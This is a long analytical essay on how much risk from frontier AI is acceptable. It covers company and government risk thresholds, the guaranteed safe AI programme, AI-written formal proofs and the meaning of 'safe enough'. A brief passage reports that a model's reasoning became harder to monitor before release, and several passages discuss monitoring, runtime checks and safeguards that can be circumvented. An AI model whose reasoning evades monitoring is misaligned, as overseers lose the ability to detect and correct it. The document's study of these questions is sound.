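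OpenAI's version, from April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but gives no probability that would count as sufficient. xAI's version, from August 2025, required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in the company's tests. Anyone with the test can check whether a model meets that limit, but nobody can say how likely a model that meets it is to cause a catastrophe.

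The company also decides what to do when a safeguard weakens. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI still released the model, relying mainly on its alignment (its tendency to behave as intended), and promised not to let the reasoning become any harder to monitor. That may have been the right limit, but the public had no part in setting it.

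Under the European Commission's code, developers have to justify the risk limits they set. For each large-scale, or "systemic", risk, a developer defines measurable "tiers" based at least partly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risks are acceptable and why this ensures that they are. It has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people might get round. If the risks are not acceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced them.

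In all this the code resembles the older safety regimes, except that it contains no figure equivalent to 1 in 10,000. A developer may even estimate a risk in words such as "moderate". Signing is voluntary, though the code is the main way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and can demand documents, run its own tests and request changes. Martino Lena objects that its officials have little power over the definitions they enforce, because developers write their own criteria and have considerable freedom over how fully to justify them.

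California has defined how severe a catastrophic AI incident must be, but not what probability of one is acceptable. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through certain routes such as help with making weapons or loss of control of a model. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each large developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify models capable of posing such a risk, and must comply with that framework.

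*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this division of labour, citing the companies' expertise and the risk that a government acting too early will lock in policies that don't work. The law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

This is a good argument for letting companies choose the precautions, but a weaker one for letting them choose how much risk the public should bear, which is a different kind of decision and one where they have billions of dollars at stake. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs, concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It named ten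 gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Britain has no law specifically on the safety of frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute, which tests models, relies on the companies' cooperation.

The government has not yet filled that first gap. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI, which the committee's chair published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The principles are that humans should stay in control, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good ends. None of them limits how much risk a developer may impose. A British factory owner can look up how likely an accident that kills 50 people can be before the regulator considers it intolerable, but an AI developer whose model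 could cause as many deaths has no such figure.

Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. Lena would instead have regulators publish a list of the points at which developers make value judgements, so that outsiders can compare and challenge the choices. That would be useful, but developers would still make the choices. A fixed standard, such as a limit on the probability of a given number of deaths, need not go out of date when models change, because it isn't defined in terms of them. The harder problem is measuring whether a model is within the limit, and a government would still depend on developers for most of that evidence.

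## What a guarantee of safety promises

A limit on risk does little good unless somebody can show that a system stays within it, and testing is an unreliable way to show this. Testers examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this episode to argue that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee. The paper, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, calls this approach guaranteed safe AI and presents it as one part of a portfolio that still includes testing.

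Proponents of guaranteed safety compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is clearer evidence for the value of theory than for the value of proof, because nobody has proved that a modern bridge will stand. Engineers calculate the loads, add a safety margin and inspect the finished bridge.

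### A model, a specification and a verifier

The approach has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that shows the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

For the hospital's dosing system, the world model would predict how a given dose affects a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require that the chance of serious harm from any recommendation be at most 1 in 10,000. The verifier would have to show that the AI's recommendations meet this requirement in the world model.

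Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that these components produce, subject to three criteria:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. It can be a "proof certificate, probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance".
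- The world model covers every potential future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than could really happen.

Under the first criterion somebody still has to choose how much risk is acceptable, so a guarantee doesn't avoid the dispute over thresholds.

An appendix gives the exact definition. A policy, π, takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. A world model, *m*, takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification, ψ, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, ψ(π, *m*), and may return a range instead of a single value. The system meets the definition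 if the verifier's output lies within a permissible set.

At the hospital, ψ could be the probability that a recommendation causes no serious harm, and the permissible set could be all probabilities of at least 0.9999. The system would qualify if the verifier returned a range from 0.99993 to 0.99998, but not if the range started at 0.9998, even though the true probability might be high enough.

The world model returns a set of distributions so that engineers can represent what they don't know. A world model of the bridge made from a new material could include both of the engineers' figures for its yearly chance of collapse, and the verifier would then have to show that the specification holds under each. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in the same way. The model can allow for a nurse giving an injection at any time within the hour, since nobody can predict exactly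 when it will happen.

### How the levels work

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The levels are comparable only within a column.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
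| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, as a black-box AI interprets it | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
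| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered |
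| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The lowest and highest levels in the world-model column, 0 and 5, both have no model. At level 0 nobody has written down the assumptions, while at level 5 the guarantee doesn't depend on any. Engineers can also mix levels within one system, using a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people who use them.

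The specification gets harder to write as the system becomes more general. Engineers routinely write one for a drone that must stay inside a given region. It is harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A simpler specification can fail to rule out some harms. If the hospital's specification required only that nobody's blood sugar fall too low, the AI could satisfy it by never recommending insulin.

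Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. But their definition also admits asymptotic guarantees, which hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. Suppose a theorem shows that the verifier's estimate of the chance of harm will approach the right answer as the computer runs for longer. After a week the estimate is 1 in 50,000. The theorem doesn't rule out that another year of computing would raise it to 1 in 500. Until the hospital knows how fast the estimate converges, the theorem gives it no guarantee about the risk to its patients.

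Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, even though level 10 sounds like the ideal. People don't need to follow a proof themselves if they trust the program that checks it, and that program can be a few hundred lines long.

### Proofs, bounds and promises to pay

People use "guarantee" to mean a proof, a bound, or a promise backed by liability, and a patient gets something very different from each.

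A proof in the strictest sense shows that the system meets its specification in every case the world model allows, so the probability of failure under that model is zero.

A bound shows only that the probability of failure is no higher than some figure. If the hospital proved that at most 1 recommendation in 10,000 causes serious harm, its system would count as guaranteed safe under the definition. At 100,000 recommendations a year, that system could still seriously harm up to ten patients a year on average. Such a guarantee doesn't promise absolute safety, and the hospital's safety case could use the same figure as its threshold.

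A shop that guarantees a washing machine promises to repair or replace it if it breaks, and can make that promise even if the machine breaks often. Similarly, the supplier of the dosing system could promise to compensate every patient the system harms, estimate the payments and add them to the price. Liability gives the supplier a reason to be careful, but it doesn't prove that the system is safe, and no one could collect compensation for human extinction. Guaranteed safe AI concerns only proofs and bounds, not compensation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists "independent verification of safety claims" and "liability and redress" as separate gaps in Britain's arrangements.

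### What the hospital can prove

The hospital's engineers could prove today that the blocking program enforces the dose cap. They can use a verifier to show that the program stops every number above 20 that the AI might send, however the AI arrived at it. They don't need a model of the patient, because the specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs.

A guarantee of safety depends on the assumption that the computer runs the program as written. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Flipping a single bit in memory could change a stored limit of 20 to 52.

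Even when the hardware works, the proof does not rule out an overdose. The program limits only the number of units recommended, and some insulin is five times as concentrated as the standard kind. If the ward stocks it and a nurse uses it to fill a standard syringe to the 20 mark, the patient receives 100 units. The program also checks each dose separately, so it would allow three recommendations of 15 units within an hour. The engineers could fix the second problem with a better specification, such as a limit on the total over four hours, but the first requires someone to check which insulin the ward stocks.

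The cap also doesn't ensure that a dose below 20 units suits the patient. That depends on the dose's effects outside the program, so the engineers would need a world model of how insulin acts in this patient's body, given recent meals, kidney function and any infection. Dalrymple and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of what the approach could do, and the world model they propose for it covers the human body and the environmental factors that affect disease. Building that model would take an enormous amount of work.

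A cautious model would allow for everything plausible, such as the patient skipping dinner or having worse kidney function than the last blood test suggested. If the verifier approves only doses that are harmless in all these cases, it may approve only a dose of zero, which leaves the diabetes untreated. To get a useful answer, the engineers have to rule out some cases, and any of those could still happen.

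They also need a mathematical definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest one in which, roughly, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose the AI recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient who needs 15. The patient's blood sugar stays high, though a little lower than it would have been without insulin. The AI has done no harm if the default is no treatment, but it has if the default is what a competent doctor would have achieved. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the default depends on context, and they describe the definition as just a starting point.

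### When the model may be wrong

Even if the engineers build a world model of their patients and prove that, in that model, the AI never causes a dangerous fall in blood sugar, the model could still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for accounting for this uncertainty in the guarantee. If a policy provably meets its specification over *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

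At each step, the chance that the model is right, given that it has been right at every earlier step, is at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these chances over *n* steps gives a chance of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the model is right throughout, in which case the proof applies.

If each recommendation counts as a step, the hospital takes 100,000 steps a year. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of no violation is about 0.90 after one year and about 0.37 after ten years, or a million steps. If 200 hospitals use the system, together they take 20 million steps a year, and the guaranteed probability that none of them violates the specification in that year is about two in a billion. To guarantee a probability of 0.999 over a million steps, the engineers would need ε to be about one in a billion.

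With a guaranteed probability of at least 0.37, the chance of harm can still be lower than 63 per cent, because a patient may come to no harm when the model is wrong. The specification is also very strict, since one bad recommendation in ten years violates it. With ε at one in a million, the hospital should expect at most one model error in a million recommendations, while its threshold allows 100 harmful ones. If each error affects only one recommendation, the system whose guarantee fell to 0.37 is at least 100 times safer than the hospital required. But for an AI that could cause a catastrophe with a single action, the strict specification is appropriate and 0.37 is a very poor result.

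The formula also requires ε to be an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right at every earlier step. If the engineers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, and not how errors at different steps are related, they can guarantee no more than 1 − *n*ε, which is 0.90 after 100,000 steps and zero after a million.

The engineers would have to estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with what happens to real patients, because the verifier can't supply it. To meet the one-in-twenty standard the hospital used in its trial, they would need about three million consecutive predictions without an error, which would take this hospital thirty years to collect. Those patients would also have to resemble future ones, because a model that leaves out kidney disease may be wrong about the same patients every time.

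Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. The hospital could return a patient to the doctors' care as soon as blood sugar falls faster than the model allows. This protects only against errors that become visible before they do serious damage.

### The argument over modelling the world

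Andrew Dickson objected to this kind of programme in 2024 because proofs apply to symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that we do know the fundamental laws for everything in ordinary experience, apart from such things as black holes and the early universe. On this view, the engineering disciplines already have formal models based on those laws, and researchers are now translating such models into languages that a proof checker can read.

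Nobody can calculate the behaviour of a kidney from particle physics, though Omohundro may well be right about the laws of physics. At larger scales, scientists use approximations, which they choose to suit the problem and usually check by experiment. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this in a footnote. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

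Omohundro's better reply is that engineers can design new systems so that a proof is possible, rather than having to verify existing ones. The dose cap is a small example, and the same idea could work for locks, computer chips and much of the software that runs power grids. It doesn't help with the patient, because engineers didn't design the human body.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software testing tool, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The developer of a guaranteed safe system must convince everyone else that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", and that the time would be better spent listing the threats directly and asking why each would or would not be a problem.

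Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated a similar objection, and answer that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. This is true, and it is useful because once the hospital has written down "the ward stocks only standard insulin", somebody can check. But a list of threats or a safety case also makes assumptions explicit. The proof adds certainty that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. That certainty is very valuable when the reasoning is long and intricate, as it is for a microprocessor, but much less so when the main doubt is about the assumptions.

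The paper also argues that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. This does not seem to follow. A poisoner needs to know only that a large dose of insulin will probably kill, while a doctor has to find the right dose for each patient. An AI might likewise know enough to do harm in one way without anyone having a model that rules out every other way.

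Hatfield-Dodds also says that model weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, are too hard to reason about. Even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The defenders have a stronger answer to this objection, because their approach doesn't require anyone to understand or verify the network. The AI can propose an action together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a small trusted program can check the proof before the AI acts. The difficulty then lies entirely in the world model and the specification.

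How serious this is depends on the claim. Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds calls this a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since we don't know what much of our own genetic material does. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest machine, one that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Without knowing anything about the human body, an engineer could prove that the machine rejects every sequence on a fixed list, but the proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

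Software has the same gap, although it is far easier to describe exactly than biology. A programmer may be able to prove that a program resists every attack of a given kind. Proving that the program will never do damage elsewhere is much harder. For instance, it might send an ordinary request that sets off an unknown fault in another company's server. The programmer would need a model of that server and of every other machine the program might reach. A general-purpose AI with internet access can reach a great many machines, and the people who use them.

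A critic and a defender could therefore agree that the programme offers provable safety modulo assumptions, meaning safety that is certain if the assumptions are true. Nobody in the debate has shown how to prove the assumptions about patients, societies or the rest of the internet. Defenders expect to make those assumptions good enough to rely on. Critics such as Hatfield-Dodds would put most of the effort elsewhere, though Hatfield-Dodds also wants formal verification to remain part of the portfolio.

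### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024 a sceptic could add that formal verification took too much labour for most purposes. The standard example was seL4, the core of an operating system. It has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and verifying it took about 20 person-years.

This objection is now much weaker. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs had been impractical for most real projects because they took years of expert effort. The new proofs took a few weeks. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

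The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the researchers turned the expected results of these tests into mathematical properties of the compiled programs. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq accepted them. For each of 239 entry points, the program will exit normally on any input below 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also found and patched bugs.

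This property is narrower than the one established for seL4, whose verifiers proved that the code does what its specification describes, because a program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer. The proofs also assume a RISC-V processor, a simplified model of Linux, and a fixed amount of memory. They don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs.

Other groups have gone beyond some of these limits. Most personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a Linux process running an x86 program from start to finish. The proof concerns the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

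In *AlphaProof Code*, Google researchers Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that their AI agents verified central security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, which are closer to what users care about. One is forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read old messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The proof checker can't check whether those 26,000 lines describe the right things, so people have to judge that.

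Errors outside a proof occur in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a common program for compressing data. According to an excerpt on the blog jmason.ie (2026), the verified code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, and the two bugs found were both outside what the proof covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that the verified program depended on.

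As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work lies in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026), who work at a company that sells formal verification, say the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Keles (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026) agrees that AI has made verification mainstream, but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A buyer who hears the phrase should ask which property the proof covers and what it assumes.

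Cheap proofs therefore remove the objection that real software is too expensive to verify, and they weaken the claim that verified code will always be rare. They also make proposals such as secure infrastructure and tamper-resistant hardware controls for AI much more plausible than they were in 2024. They do little to answer Dickson's doubts about biology or Hatfield-Dodds's demand for evidence that the model matches the world. Claude wrote millions of lines of proof about compression libraries and file readers, but those proofs don't limit what Claude might do, and nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for a frontier model.

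Britain still puts public money into the wider research programme through Safeguarded AI, which is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared. The *Funded projects* page lists funding as open and describes teams working on formal verification, category theory (a branch of mathematics that can help combine models) and how such systems would fit into society.

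AI may eventually help with the harder parts too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates give different answers. For the hospital, it might find a case where a patient's blood sugar stays within the permitted range under two specifications, but the patient gets no insulin for a day under one of them. A doctor would see at once which specification to reject. It is less clear who could judge a specification of what a general-purpose model may do to a whole society.

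## Does "safe enough" only make sense in contrast with a guarantee?

A company that calls its model safe enough seems to admit that it can't prove the model safe. It is tempting to go further and treat "safe enough" as a polite name for whatever is left when nobody can supply a guarantee. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. "Safe enough" marks a shortfall from full safety.
2. Nobody can understand a shortfall without understanding what it falls short of.
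3. Full safety, in this debate, is guaranteed safety.

So nobody can understand "safe enough" without the idea of a guarantee.

If this is right, the hospital can't know what it is claiming when it calls its dosing system "safe enough" without knowing what a guarantee would be. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

### What the phrase means and what it suggests

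If a vendor tells a ward manager that the dosing system is safe enough, the manager will probably suspect that some danger remains. The philosopher Paul Grice explained suspicions like this by separating what words mean from what a speaker suggests by using them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do. But the speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction, so "not all" isn't part of what "some" means. Grice called such a suggestion an implicature. A speaker can't cancel part of the literal meaning this way. For example, "She is a widow, and indeed has never married" is a contradiction.

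The vendor can say "The system is safe enough for the general wards, and in fact we have proved that it cannot harm anyone" without contradiction. This sounds odd because the second half makes the first hardly worth mentioning, but both halves can be true. The vendor can also say "safe enough, but not proved safe" without sounding repetitive, as it would if "safe enough" already meant "not proved safe". The shortfall in premise 1 is therefore an implicature and not part of the phrase's meaning.

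The word "enough" also counts against the premise, because it sets a minimum and no maximum. The linguist Erlewine (2024) discusses the sentence "Fred is old enough to drive", which becomes true when Fred is 18 and is still true when Fred is 40. Similarly, if the dosing system is safe enough with one harmful error in 10,000 recommendations, it is also safe enough with none. In a later paper, *On the role of causation in sufficiency and excess* (2025), Erlewine argues that "enough" has more to do with causes than with minimums, so that, roughly, Fred's age is what allows Fred to drive. The premise would still fail on that account, because a system that cannot harm anyone can also be allowed on the wards on the basis of its safety.

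The phrase suggests a shortfall because of what the speaker leaves out. Grice assumed that people in a conversation normally cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the purpose requires. A vendor who had a proof would presumably mention it, so the manager infers from the vendor's silence that there isn't one, but only if the manager thought a proof was possible. When a mechanic says that a set of tyres is safe enough for another winter, the driver concludes that the tyres are a bit worn, not that the mechanic tried to prove them safe and failed. The suggested shortfall varies with the conversation, as we should expect of an implicature and not of a fixed meaning.

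Kaas and Habli use "safe", "safe enough" and "acceptably safe" as synonyms. Grice's distinction shows how an engineer can reasonably do that even though patients take the longer phrases as an admission of danger.

"Safe enough" would still make sense if every machine came with a proof that it was harmless. A defender of the argument might reply that nobody would bother to say it then, which is probably true. But everyone understands the sentence "a teaspoon is light enough to lift", though nobody bothers to say that either.

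### Counterfeit coins

The premise about shortfalls seems like common sense, and it resembles an argument that was popular among philosophers in the 1940s and 1950s. In *Dilemmas*, Ryle (1954) used a version of it against people who reason that because our senses sometimes deceive us, they may always deceive us. Ryle pointed out that forgers would have nothing to forge in a country with no coinage. Where there are coins, a citizen may suspect any one of them but cannot suppose that all of them are counterfeit, because there would be no answer to the question "Counterfeits of what?" Ryle added that ice could not be thin if it could not be thick.

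Norman Malcolm argued that some words work in pairs, such as "vague" and "clear" or "probable" and "certain", and that each needs its opposite. On this view, a philosopher who says that every word is vague makes "vague" useless, because nothing is left to contrast it with. Someone could similarly argue that if no frontier model will ever have a safety guarantee, calling a model "merely safe enough" contrasts it with nothing.

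Ryle's two examples differ, though. Nobody can forge coins unless real ones exist, but thin ice requires only that thick ice be possible. Every pond in the country might have thin ice on a mild winter's day.

Singer, in *The Polarity Fallacy*, sorts out the difference by distinguishing three ways in which a pair of terms can depend on each other:

- They are conceptually polar if nobody can understand one without understanding the other.
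- They are existentially polar if an instance of one cannot exist unless an instance of the other does.
- They are epistemically polar if nobody can identify an instance of one without reference to the other.

Existential polarity implies conceptual polarity, but not the reverse. Singer's fallacy is to infer that because two ideas are connected, there must be instances of both. People commit it when they claim that there could be no freedom without slavery. At most, understanding freedom requires the idea of slavery, which people can get by imagining it. Similarly, peace doesn't require a war somewhere else.

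"Safe enough" and "guaranteed" are not existentially polar. Many lifts were safe enough to ride in before anyone had verified a line of code, and they would have been safe enough if nobody ever had. The two are not epistemically polar either. To find out whether its system is safe enough, the hospital estimates how often the system makes a harmful error and compares the result with a threshold, and neither step involves a guarantee. That leaves conceptual polarity, which the dependence argument requires.

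Even counterfeiting may require only a design for a genuine coin, which is less than Ryle thought. Suppose a new republic publishes the design of its first coin, a forger starts stamping copies that night, and the government falls before the mint has struck any. Every coin of that design in circulation is counterfeit, although no genuine one was ever made. A guarantee for a frontier model is in roughly the same position, since it has a published definition but no example, and a model can still fall short of it.

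### Which contrast the phrase needs

The main critic of this style of argument was Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*. Grant imagined a world in which every surface is either flat or concave, and nobody has ever seen or thought of a convex one. The inhabitants could still have a word for "concave", which they would use for the same surfaces that we do and contrast with "flat". The principle that opposites need each other wrongly implies that they could not. Grant accepted that a word needs some contrast to mean anything, but denied that it needs one particular opposite.

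"Safe enough" contrasts with "not safe enough". A hospital that accepts one dosing system and rejects another is using this contrast, even if nobody there has heard of formal verification. The term gets its meaning from the contrast with systems that fall below the safety threshold, not, as in the dependence argument, from the contrast with a system that is safer than it needs to be.

The scale of danger has a zero at one end, but people can judge degrees of danger without having that zero in mind. Temperature also has a lowest possible value, and people judged bathwater warm enough for thousands of years before any physicist worked that out. They only needed to be able to tell warmer from colder. In the same way, somebody can rank two bridges by how dangerous they are, and decide that only one is safe enough, without thinking about zero danger.

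Ryle's argument shows that the idea of an unsafe action depends on the idea of a safe one, but not that it depends on the idea of a guarantee. Another of his examples is a proof-reader who misses the occasional misprint. Each miss counts as a mistake only because somebody could have seen the misprint, and another person can show that it was missed by finding it. As Ryle put it, "Only paths that can be kept can be strayed from." Likewise, a harmful dose is an error only because there was a better dose to give. The hospital therefore needs the idea of a dose that does the patient no harm, but not the idea of a system that always gives one. Ryle makes nearly this point when he says that the proof-reader's chance of a mistake never falls to nil but can become negligible. A publisher can decide that such a person is reliable enough without imagining an infallible proof-reader.

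Grant argues that "merely safe enough" would still mean something even if guarantees for frontier models turned out to be impossible. In Grant's example, art historians discover that Vermeer painted none of the pictures now attributed to him. There would then be no genuine Vermeers, but "all these Vermeers are false" would still be meaningful and true, because we know the difference between genuine and false from banknotes, antiques and other painters. People likewise know what a proof is from geometry and verified software, so they can understand the statement that no frontier model has one, even if none ever will.

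Premise 2 is therefore true in a weak sense. To call a payment short, I need some idea of the full amount, but nobody has to have that much money. The premise also doesn't imply that the standard of comparison must be a guarantee.

### A harmless system and a proved one

The last premise brings guarantees into the argument by treating full safety and guaranteed safety as the same thing, but a system can have either one without the other. Suppose a hospital uses a dosing system for ten years and it never harms a patient, because it would have given a harmless dose to any patient who could have come in. That system was fully safe, but it had no guarantee, since nobody had proved this or even knew it. Suppose a second hospital's system does have a guarantee, in the form of a proved bound on harm. It still isn't fully safe, because it seriously harms a few patients in an average year, as the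 bound allows.

The two hospitals differ both in how much harm their systems would do and in how good a reason anyone has to believe claims about those systems. The premise treats these as one difference. "Safe enough" describes how much harm a system would do, while a proof, a trial or a safety case provides a reason to believe a claim about it.

Kaas and Habli treat safety as a condition of the system, and the claim in a safety case as a claim to know that the system is in that condition. This knowledge rests on a reliable process, such as competent people reading good test results, but it is fallible, like most of what we know. They argue that nobody can have infallible knowledge that an AI system is safe, because its behaviour can differ from what its developers intended, its inner workings are hard to interpret, and people may copy it into settings that its developers never studied.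 In their example, a system trained on patients in London to predict when they can come off a ventilator may systematically misjudge patients at a hospital in Tokyo.

If Kaas and Habli are right, every real claim about the safety of an AI system is imperfectly warranted. Some systems might still be completely harmless, but we would never be certain which.

A defender could repair the premise by replacing "guaranteed safety" with "absolute safety", which, unlike a guarantee, is a state of the system. But then the argument would no longer be about guarantees, and would conclude only that "safe enough" depends on the idea of no danger. It would also still rely on the mistaken claim about what "safe enough" means.

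It is more plausible that a guarantee depends on an idea of "safe enough", since a guarantee has to be a guarantee of something. Dalrymple and colleagues call for developers to supply quantitative assessments, partly so that society could require a definite level of safety, for instance by limiting how often per year accidents of each size may happen. Unless that limit is zero, choosing it means deciding how safe is safe enough. They also describe what they want as "a positive safety case providing quantifiable guarantees", which treats a guarantee as something a safety case can contain, not as its opposite.

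### Builders with no idea of proof

An imaginary case helps test whether someone could have the idea of "safe enough" without the idea of a guarantee. Some villagers build timber footbridges. They load each new beam with three heavy people and burn it if it sags by more than a hand's breadth. They replace a beam when they can push a thumb into the rot. If a bridge has to take a loaded cart, they use four beams instead of two. They know that bridges sometimes fall anyway. They have no mathematics beyond counting, have never come across the idea of a proof, and make no promises.

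Imagthe builders in a town have never heard of proofs, and one of them says that a bridge is safe enough for a person but not for a cart. This claim seems perfectly clear. The other builders can disagree with it, check the beams and act on the answer. If the bridge collapses under a child, they will all agree that the claim was wrong or that the child was very unlucky. If a mathematician taught them about proofs, they would learn a new way to support their claims about bridges, but it's hard to believe that they hadn't understood those claims before.

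The builders' absolute trust in the bedrock on the far bank does not show that they have the idea of a guarantee, because trusting something absolutely is different from having a proof or a proved bound. If we use "guarantee" for anything that people never think to doubt, the dependence argument may still hold, but it will no longer be about the programme called guaranteed safe AI.

The builders use the hand's breadth and the thumb as something like a threshold. If a builder called bridges safe enough but could never say, even roughly, what would make one not safe enough, the claim would mean little.

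### The fight over "reasonable assurance"

The best evidence that "safe enough" depends on a contrast with a guarantee is how people define similar standards in writing. Auditors, for example, use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of assurance, which appears to define the standard by how it differs from absolute assurance.

California's legislators argued at length over the same words in 2024, while considering a bill called SB 1047. It would have applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It concerned harms such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. One draft, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, would have let a developer make a "positive safety determination" about a model if the developer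 could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin for safety.

By June the wording had changed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a developer would have to write a safety protocol before training began. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and identify tests sufficient to provide that assurance.

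Opponents of California's AI safety bill said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of their models could cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) objects that the bill did not require this. Researchers at Caltech called the demand virtually impossible to meet, but the bill's text at the time already specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Legislators later replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks the misreading probably contributed to that change. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

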